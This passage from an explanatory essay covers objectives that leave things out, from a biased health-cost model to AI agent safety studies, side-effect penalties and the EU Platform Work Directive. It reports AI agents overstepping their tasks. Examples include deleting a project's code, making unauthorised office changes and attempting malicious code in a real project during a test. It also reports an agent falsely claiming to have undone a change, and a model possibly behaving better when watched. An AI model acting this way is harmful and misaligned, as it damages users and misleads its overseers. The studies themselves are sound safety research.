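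The objective left out health, and adding it removed most of the bias, as one would expect with an omission. But nobody had written a rule that favoured White patients. The model learned to favour them from spending records, and health had to be added through the training data. Correcting the records would not have helped, because they were accurate about spending and biased only as a measure of need. The people in charge did not have to be replaced either, since the company confirmed the problem and worked on a solution.

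Predicting cost was a reasonable choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. But preventing emergencies may be the best way to save money, and a model of total costs does not distinguish emergency costs from other costs.

Obermeyer saw a similar mistake in Stanford's vaccine formula, although people wrote it by hand. In GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, he attributes both problems to "asking the algorithm to answer the wrong question". He thought Stanford erred partly by giving too much weight to who would become seriously ill and too little to who was likely to catch the virus. A hospital could rewrite such a formula in an afternoon, while the cost model needed new training data. In both cases, someone first had to notice that the objective was wrong.

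### What agents do about limits nobody mentions

The cost model's inputs included patients' diagnoses, but it used them only as far as they helped predict spending. Language models have much broader knowledge, including of many considerations that their users never mention. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Despite their broad knowledge, agents often failed to act on unstated requirements in tests such as *NormGym*, described earlier.

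Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used 144 tasks in which a second model simulated the tools, so no real files were at risk. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible, without saying that important files should be kept. In another, a patient needs a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the agent has to look up how much. A grader, also a language model, scored each attempt for safety from 0 to 3, using a list of risks that the agent did not have.

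All 19 open-weight models in the study (models whose parameters anyone can download) scored poorly. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more, which Plaut calls a "bias for action". GPT-5 mini, however, did well on both safety and helpfulness, so Plaut chose it as one of the graders.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for harmless requests that lead agents to do harm. They began with ordinary computer tasks. For each one, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a small change to the wording that might cause it. An agent then carried out the reworded request on a computer, and the system revised the wording based on the result, checking that it stayed realistic and innocent. In one example, a user asked for a new account with restricted access. The agent set it up but also turned on password logins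 for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

The researchers used 361 starting points. The search led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to cause harm in up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and up to 60.8% of those involving several applications. The search kept rewriting each request until it caused harm or the attempts ran out, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They do show that wordings that lead to harm are easy to find. Human reviewers checked 117 of the successful requests and confirmed that they were harmless as written. Many of these requests also led other companies' agents to do harm.

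Jones and colleagues excluded simple blunders, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". They counted a case only if the agent's written reasoning showed it working deliberately towards the harmful result. The agent had usually misread what the task required. That makes the cases more relevant to omission, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached a decision.

### Reports of real damage

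To study coding agents outside the laboratory, Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from the software site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing damage. Among the reports of harm or attack with enough detail to judge, 40% involved losses that could not be fully reversed. In 68% of those that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

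The collection cannot show how often agents destroy files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, and people rarely report those. It is more useful for identifying causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports. In 76 of them it pursued the wrong goal, for instance deleting files it should have archived, and in 50 it went beyond the task. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Failures in the surrounding software, which is supposed to block dangerous commands, contributed to even more reports, 218 in all. (A report can have several causes.)

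The three repairs help to sort these cases. In 28 reports, the user had given an instruction, but the software dropped it when shortening a long session to save space. The agent then worked as if the user had never given the instruction, and restoring the text would be the natural repair. In 38 reports, including at least ten of those 28, the agent ignored an instruction it still had. Repeating the instruction might not help there, so the behaviour is a matter for training. In 21 reports, an outsider had hidden commands for the agent in a file or web page, so somebody did intend the harm, though not the user or the developer.

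*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes two cases that illustrate this difference. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud computing for a small dataset and did not mention a budget. The agent chose a database meant for large companies at $375 a month, and six months later the developer got a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been enough. A spending limit in the request might well have prevented this. In the other case, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had undone the change. This developer had already stated the relevant limit, so adding one to the request would not have helped.

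Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 such failures among 16,586 GitHub issues and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. Like Zhong and colleagues' collection, theirs shows that serious failures happen in ordinary work but not how common they are.

### Knowing a consideration and giving it weight

An agent that ignores a limit may be unaware of it, or may be aware of it and give it too little weight. A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agent can finish a task immediately, which is worth 10 units to it, or ask the user first, which is worth 8 because of the delay. Finishing immediately has a probability p of harming someone, and the agent gives harm a weight of w. Finishing is then worth

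10 − w × p,

and the agent asks first if this is less than 8.

| Weight on harm | If it estimates a 10% chance of harm | If it estimates a 90% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes (9.9) | Finishes (9.1) |
| 10 | Finishes (9) | Asks (1) |
| 30 | Asks (7) | Asks (−17) |

Only the agent with a weight of 10 changes its behaviour when it gets better information. The agent with a weight of 1 would finish the task even if it were certain of causing harm. It could still say correctly how likely the harm was if asked, because the answer depends only on p. Foot's merchants were in much the same position, since they knew that their cooking oil was poisonous.

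Language models do not contain a formula like this, and as the debate about deep learning showed, they may not be maximising anything. But researchers can still measure the weight of a fact by giving it to an agent, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each of its commands has changed and lets it reverse the changes. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, so it had lacked information when it ran the command. In the other 3, the changes appeared to fit the task, and the agent left them in place.

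A more troubling result came from UK AISI's investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to insert malicious code into someone's software project. The attempt failed, and UK AISI reported no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally available models were off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour.

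In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated replays of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. By the measure above, that fact had no restraining weight in the model's actions, although the model used it correctly in its answers.

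Another possible explanation is that the model falsely believed its targets were simulated, in which case it might give adequate weight to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the targets were part of the simulation. Its answers to direct questions are evidence against this explanation, but a model in a test may have reason to doubt what the testers tell it. The replays are therefore strong evidence that a model's answers can differ from its actions, but weaker evidence about why. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

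The gap plausibly comes from training. Models learn facts about harm mainly by predicting large amounts of text, while much of their behaviour as agents comes from later training that rewards finished tasks. That later training does not necessarily make a fact influence a model's actions as much as it influences what the model says. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, for example, the late version of o3 followed the grader's preferences more than those of o3's developers.

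Plaut's experiments show how far training can change an agent's behaviour without anyone adding a rule about a particular danger. He trained four small models to prefer the safer of two attempts at the same task. They became much safer on tasks they had not seen in training, and kept 84% of that gain when he later trained them to be helpful. Plaut did not test whether the models' knowledge of the risks had changed, but the paired attempts were examples of how to act on a task and did not list its dangers.

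With all of Plaut's training methods, making the models safer also made them complete less of what users asked, even when he trained for safety and helpfulness at once. Some attempts in the training data achieved both, typically by gathering information and then offering the user a choice, but the models did not learn to do this reliably.

Other evidence also suggests that the problem depends on the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being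 tested. The newer models may give more weight to avoiding harm to people, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being watched.

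## Ways to make a system answer to what was left out

Remedies differ mainly in how much designers have to know about what was left out, and those that require less knowledge usually protect people less reliably. Designers who know that a courier scheduler ignores rest can make it account for rest. Often they know less, and may only suspect that something is missing or find out when couriers complain.

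### Adding a term or a limit

In the example of the courier's shift, a delivery takes 8 minutes and r minutes of rest are worth 2√r deliveries. An optimiser that counts only deliveries achieves a total value of 60, against a best possible 68. Suppose the designers don't know the value of rest but set a minimum of 30 minutes because it sounds reasonable. The optimiser then schedules exactly 30 minutes, and the total becomes

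60 − 30/8 + 2√30 ≈ 67.2.

The limit is less than half the ideal 64 minutes, yet it achieves 90% of the possible gain.

| Minimum rest | Average deliveries | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 58.75 | 65.1 |
| 30 minutes | 56.25 | 67.2 |
| 64 minutes | 52 | 68 |
| 120 minutes | 45 | 66.9 |
| 300 minutes | 22.5 | 57.1 |

Any minimum rest time below 256 minutes is better than no minimum. A fixed weight per minute of rest was much harder to get right, because a tiny change in it could turn no rest into a whole day of rest. Designers can set a minimum with only a rough idea of how much rest is enough, without knowing what rest is worth in deliveries.

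The designers have to define what counts as rest. A program could meet a 30-minute minimum with thirty gaps of one minute. If the designers then require an unbroken break, the program might schedule it at the start of the shift, before the courier is tired. Its objective favours a more useful time only if that leads to more deliveries, so each new version of the limit can leave out something else.

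Designers can also add a term to the reward when they train AI agents by reinforcement learning, for example by deducting points whenever an agent runs a destructive command. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising only specific actions that a machine can check, and not a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone had a success rate of zero in every run.

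### Penalising side effects in general

A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting might instead penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. A robot that carries boxes would then avoid knocking over a vase, even though nobody had mentioned vases.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It compares the situations an agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about by doing nothing:

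penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states of the world. R₀(s) measures how easily the agent could have reached state s after doing nothing, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately), and R(s) measures how easily it can reach s now. Suppose the vase is whole in half of all states, and R₀ is 0.9 for each of them. Breaking the vase makes R equal 0 for all of them, so the penalty is 0.45. In one of the researchers' tests, the shortest route to a goal involved pushing a box into a corner, where the agent could never move it again. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route that kept the box movable.

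Alex Turner and colleagues followed with attainable utility preservation. Designers choose a set of auxiliary objectives, and the agent loses points for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

score = R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing).

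R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is the best the agent could achieve on auxiliary objective i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the box-carrying robot has three auxiliary objectives: putting the vase on the windowsill, stacking the boxes by the door, and reaching the far corner. If it does nothing, it could later score 10 on each. The direct route earns a reward of 5 but breaks the vase, which reduces the first figure from 10 to 0. A detour earns 4. Either way, carrying a box raises the stacking figure from 10 to 11, and the formula penalises that as well because it counts gains as well as losses. (All these numbers are invented.) The scores are

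direct route: 5 − λ × 11/30

detour: 4 − λ × 1/30.

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 3 and takes the detour if λ is between 3 and 120. Above 120, it does nothing, because even the detour scores less than zero.

The seemingly wide range of safe values depends on the choice of auxiliary objectives. Without the objective about the windowsill, both routes have the same penalty, and the robot takes the direct route at any penalty strength that lets it work at all. The designers therefore need at least one objective that a broken vase would affect, though they don't have to think of vases when choosing it.

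Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds and later in SafeLife, a larger game in which an agent can disrupt patterns of living cells. Their agents generally finished the task with less damage than agents without the penalty. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires calculating the best possible result for every auxiliary objective and has no principled way to choose λ. Their method adjusts λ after each observed harm to keep the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, so someone must still be able to recognise the harm.

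Both penalties have a more basic limitation for software that manages people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that they protect "the agent's own options". A dispatch program that denies a courier a break today can still assign the same shifts tomorrow, so its options hardly change and the penalty is close to zero. A penalty on irreversible change will also miss most harm that someone could later undo. Boston's school timetable, for instance, could have been reversed after a year of disrupted childcare.

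The same paper describes an alternative from Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose agents learn from feedback which side effects to avoid. These agents put the assigned task first and reduce side effects only as long as performance on the task falls by no more than a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 5%, a courier scheduler could give up three deliveries, enough for 24 minutes of rest. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order, so an agent must keep harm to other people within an acceptable limit before it pursues its objective. This protects people better when the two conflict, but someone must first decide how much harm is acceptable.

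### Side effects of AI agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly relies on permissions rather than a general idea of impact. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program flagged any other changes the model made. This is a closed-world assumption that protects the user by treating every unlisted change as forbidden.

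The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. A test that checked only whether the task was done would have counted that 12.8% as successes. In one type of task, the user asked to move a meeting, and the unauthorised change was sending new invitations to outside partners.

Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models have since appeared. Many of the failures came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The models had been instructed to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of them. On unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test measures whether an agent exceeded its permission, not how much harm resulted.

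Writing a list of permissions for every task takes a lot of work. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) instead labels each tool once, by whether it only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. The agent must ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. A designer can therefore protect a calendar from unwanted deletions without predicting which meetings matter.

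The researchers trained small models in a simulated office with these labels. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar types of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had not seen. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to the shop. Models that had not seen the labels had learned to ask when using tools with particular names, and they asked much less often in the shop. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly might not ask before assigning a courier a shift without a break, because somebody could correct the shift later.

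A penalty can also be effective when researchers know which harm to measure. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did each other favours that bypassed the usual workflow, sometimes harming an absent team. After the researchers penalised this harm, it occurred in 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, down from 43.9%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and those asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier actions instead helped agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. Such a check depends on damage showing up as an error, which often happens in code but seldom happens with harms such as a courier's tiredness.

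### Treating the written objective as evidence

Software could also take account of the fact that its designers may have left something out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017. Their agent does not take the written objective as final. It asks which true objectives could have led a competent designer to write it, given the settings the designer had in mind:

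P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true, setting) × P(true).

In one demonstration, designers wrote a reward for a robot crossing grass and dirt, and the robot then had to cross a map that also contained lava. An ordinary planner went through the lava because the reward included no penalty for it. A risk-averse agent that treated the value of lava as unknown went around it.

Suppose a company develops a courier scheduler in a city where a collective agreement fixes rest at an hour a day, gives it an objective that counts only deliveries, and then uses it in a city without such an agreement. The scheduler could not change the amount of rest in the first city, so its designers would have written the same objective whether or not they valued rest. The omission is therefore no evidence about whether rest matters, and gives the scheduler no reason to change the probability it started with. If it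 starts with a 50% chance that rest is worth 2√r deliveries and a 50% chance that rest is worth nothing, the expected value is √r and the best plan has 16 minutes of rest. If it starts with a 90% chance that rest has that value, the best plan has about 52 minutes.

The same omission leads to a different conclusion if the designers wrote the objective for a city where the program did control rest. Suppose designers who valued rest would have left it out 10% of the time, and designers who didn't would always have left it out. A starting chance of 50% that rest matters then falls to 1 in 11, and the best plan has about half a minute of rest.

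That inference is sensible when designers are careful, but it penalises couriers whose designers forgot about rest. Boston's main goals left out disruption to families even though the program was free to cause it, so an agent reasoning this way would have taken the omission as evidence that disruption was unimportant. The method also requires somebody to include rest, or something related to it, among the things people might value. It works best when the world has changed since the designers wrote the objective, and much less well when they overlooked something from the start.

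### Optimising less

Another approach is to assume that the objective is incomplete and limit how hard the system pursues it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser in 2016. It starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those that human dispatchers have made, and ranks them by the objective. It then picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, instead of taking the best plan it can find.

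Suppose dispatchers have always given couriers between 30 and 90 minutes of rest, with every amount equally common. A quantiliser that counts only deliveries and picks from the top 10% of these shifts will choose one with 30 to 36 minutes of rest. The average value is about 67.4, compared with 60 for a full optimiser, even though the quantiliser's objective leaves out rest. But if dispatchers have given between 0 and 60 minutes, the top 10% contains only shifts with 6 minutes or less, and the average value is about 62.9. The quantiliser gives couriers only as much rest as dispatchers gave them in the most productive shifts.

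Its main guarantee is a limit on how much more likely rare disasters can become. Choosing from the top 10% makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was among the original plans, so a type of harm that occurred in 1 in 1,000 of those plans will occur in at most 1 in 100 of the plans the quantiliser chooses. The guarantee weakens when a system makes many separate decisions. If a harm requires three particular choices in a row and the system quantilises each independently, the harm could become 1,000 times as likely. The method also gives up the benefits of plans that no dispatcher would have thought of.

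Designers can also use an ordinary optimiser and stop it early, which would have given the best result in the feed example. Neth suggests letting a system optimise the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether things were improving overall, not the value of each attribute. He mentions similar work by Karwowski and colleagues on early stopping in reinforcement learning.

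Even this knowledge can be hard to get. If the company running the feed noticed the decline only after diversity and well-being had fallen to 1, overall value would be back where it started. Neth adds that things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimiser, such as a natural disaster, so people might stop a useful system or keep a harmful one. He also notes that an AI system would have to let people switch it off. Managers can easily switch off a courier scheduler, but they are more likely to keep it running because it is profitable.

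### Revising the objective repeatedly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can do better if they keep changing the objective. Their results assume the compactness condition described earlier and diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more value than the last and uses at least as many resources.

The first proposal is an optimiser that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Under Proposition 2, any improvement in its proxy score is then a real improvement, provided the proxy values the included attributes as people do. This prevents harm but can also block improvements. In the feed example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of budget. The remaining 2 units are just enough to keep revenue and engagement quality at 1, so the optimiser can do nothing.

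If omitted attributes can change, the guarantee no longer holds. In Proposition 3, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst possible optimiser, which might destroy a large amount of diversity to gain a tiny amount of revenue. The only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for an included one.

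Theorem 3 then identifies which attributes to include. For each one, divide the value of a small increase by the resources it uses. They call the result the attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s),

where s is the amount of the attribute, U is overall value and C is resource use. If the objective includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and values them as people do, any efficient improvement in it also improves overall value, as long as the world does not change too much.

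In the feed, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement quality start at 1, so their sensitivity is 0.5, while diversity and well-being start at 7, with a sensitivity of about 0.07. The company was therefore right to optimise revenue and quality at first. It should stop when each attribute reaches 5, because all four sensitivities are then equal. If it continues until revenue and quality reach 6, diversity and well-being fall to about 3.7 and become the more sensitive pair, so the company should then optimise those two instead.

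Under Proposition 4, repeated revision reliably improves matters only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to update the objective before it stops being valid. A program that rewrites a feed every minute would need much more frequent checks than a school timetable that changes once a year.

Proposition 5 combines revision with keeping the other attributes fixed. At each step, people choose the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser trades one for the other without changing the rest. In the feed, two such steps are enough.

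| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After trading diversity for revenue | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After trading well-being for quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible result in general, but acknowledge that both of its requirements are hard to meet in practice.

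Neth replies that the strategy assumes the company can make the measurements whose absence created the problem. The company has to measure well-being when its turn comes and hold it constant at other times. It must also know how each attribute affects overall value to calculate sensitivities. If people could measure everything, he writes, "it's not clear why we should use proxies at all".

The reply is convincing where something cannot be measured, but weaker where measuring it is only slow or expensive. The Boston researchers, for example, found what their proxy for bus routes lacked by checking it against finished timetables. A platform might be unable to assess couriers' tiredness before every order, but it could survey them twice a year and adjust the minimum rest. Such surveys would not meet the conditions of Proposition 5, but they would give the platform a reason to revise its objective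 and some idea of which way to change it.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Couriers often notice what the software leaves out before the platform does. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives them several ways to find out how the software treats them and to challenge it. The directive covers companies that use automated systems to organise work through apps or websites, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. It would probably not cover Amazon's warehouses or Gap's shops.

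Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers which kinds of decision their automated systems take or support. Platforms must also disclose the main parameters, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. Workers must receive a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives must receive the details before a system comes into use. A union that has the main parameters can look for what is missing, though the article does not require platforms to list what their software ignores. Deliveroo never disclosed its formula in the Bologna case, even to the court. Under Article 21, courts must be able to order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information.

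Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other decision that causes equivalent harm.

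Article 11 lets workers challenge a platform's decisions. If a platform suspends a courier, for example, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and name a contact person with whom the courier can discuss them. If the courier asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation where correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it, so one successful complaint could lead to a change in the objective for everyone.

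The directive applies less clearly to a ranking like Deliveroo's, which never closed an account but left some riders with few sessions to book. The directive's explanatory recitals define restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. A court could reasonably conclude that moving a rider from the second booking group to the third is such a limit and that a human must make that decision. Platforms would probably argue that the rider could still book whatever was left.

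The directive also deals with some omissions directly. Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to workers' health, and bars them from using the systems in a way that puts workers under undue pressure. Platforms would then have to consider a courier's tiredness when designing their software, but only if the courier counts as an employee. Article 5 makes that status easier to obtain by presuming that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. The rules on disclosure and human oversight also cover the self-employed.

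### Where the directive stood at its deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), and about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

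The Brussels Times reported that the European Commission's Roxana Mînzatu urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Until a state acts, a courier there generally cannot enforce the new rights against a private platform, because EU directives bind governments.

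Some of the delay may be temporary. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European trade unions' institute, who was not especially surprised by delays in countries with recent or coming elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. She was more worried that the Czech government might use the directive to weaken labour protections in other sectors. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and suspects that some governments are waiting for a weaker version.

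### Excusing an absence without knowing the reason

The Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo for ignoring why riders had missed their sessions. But a platform can excuse an illness or a strike only if it knows about it, and Article 7 of the directive limits what its automated systems may find out. They may not infer a worker's health or union membership, predict whether someone will take collective action, or collect personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms cannot avoid these limits by asking for consent because, according to the recitals, workers are often not truly free to refuse.

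The limits make sense because a platform that could predict strikes could penalise likely strikers in advance, and one that could infer illness could stop offering shifts to people with chronic conditions. But a score that deducts points for every absence, with no data on the reasons, seems to comply fully with Article 7. Deliveroo's ranking also lacked data on reasons. Discrimination law still applies to such a score, so the platform has to protect ill and striking workers without using its software to investigate them.

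The text does not clearly prevent a rider from giving a sick note to a member of staff, since reading a note is different from having software infer an illness. The staff member could check the note and record only that the absence was excused, and the software would leave that session out of the calculation. If the same label also covered accidents, childcare and other protected reasons, it would reveal little about any one rider. An app that collected the note while the rider was at home sick might be less clearly allowed, because the rider would not be working at the time.

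A platform could also excuse some absences without asking for reasons. The rider who attended 18 of 21 sessions has a reliability of about 86%. If everyone could miss two sessions without penalty, the platform would count 18 out of 19, or about 95%. This protects privacy completely and requires no staff, but it works poorly for longer illnesses. A rider who missed seven of the 21 sessions would still score only 14 out of 19, or about 74%. The allowance would also excuse people who stayed away for trivial reasons.

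Checking for discrimination raises a similar problem. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate equal treatment, but a platform that does not know who is ill or belongs to a union cannot easily compare their scores with other people's. Workers' representatives could ask members to volunteer their own records. Volunteers may not be typical, so a union might not be able to establish how many riders lost work, but it could use the records to show how particular absences affect a score.

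### Whether reviewers correct automated decisions

The evidence on human review is mixed, and none of it comes from the directive yet. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-care model, the doctors' judgement raised Black patients' share of enrolment, but only by about a tenth as much as choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have.

Human review of automated decisions is sometimes only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases in which Uber had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The directive's requirements on training, authority and protection from dismissal for reviewers are meant to prevent this, but they do not set a minimum time for each review.

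Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Staff could hear the caller's account and look at records themselves, so they had information that could reveal errors or omissions in the score.

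A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs is no better placed than the software to notice what was left out. Someone checking a rider's ranking would see only that the rider missed a session, and would confirm that the calculation was correct. Reviewers also need permission to act on what they learn. In the Universal Credit cases, officials could see that two wages had arrived in one month, but the regulations did not allow them to move one of the payments to another month.

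Even good reviewers can correct only the decisions that reach them. Suppose a score wrongly lowers the ranking of 1,000 couriers, 5% of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases. Only 40 couriers get their places back, while correcting the score would help all 1,000. Many of the other 960 may not know anything went wrong, because a courier who sees few shifts on a Monday afternoon cannot tell whether couriers who booked earlier took them or there was little work.
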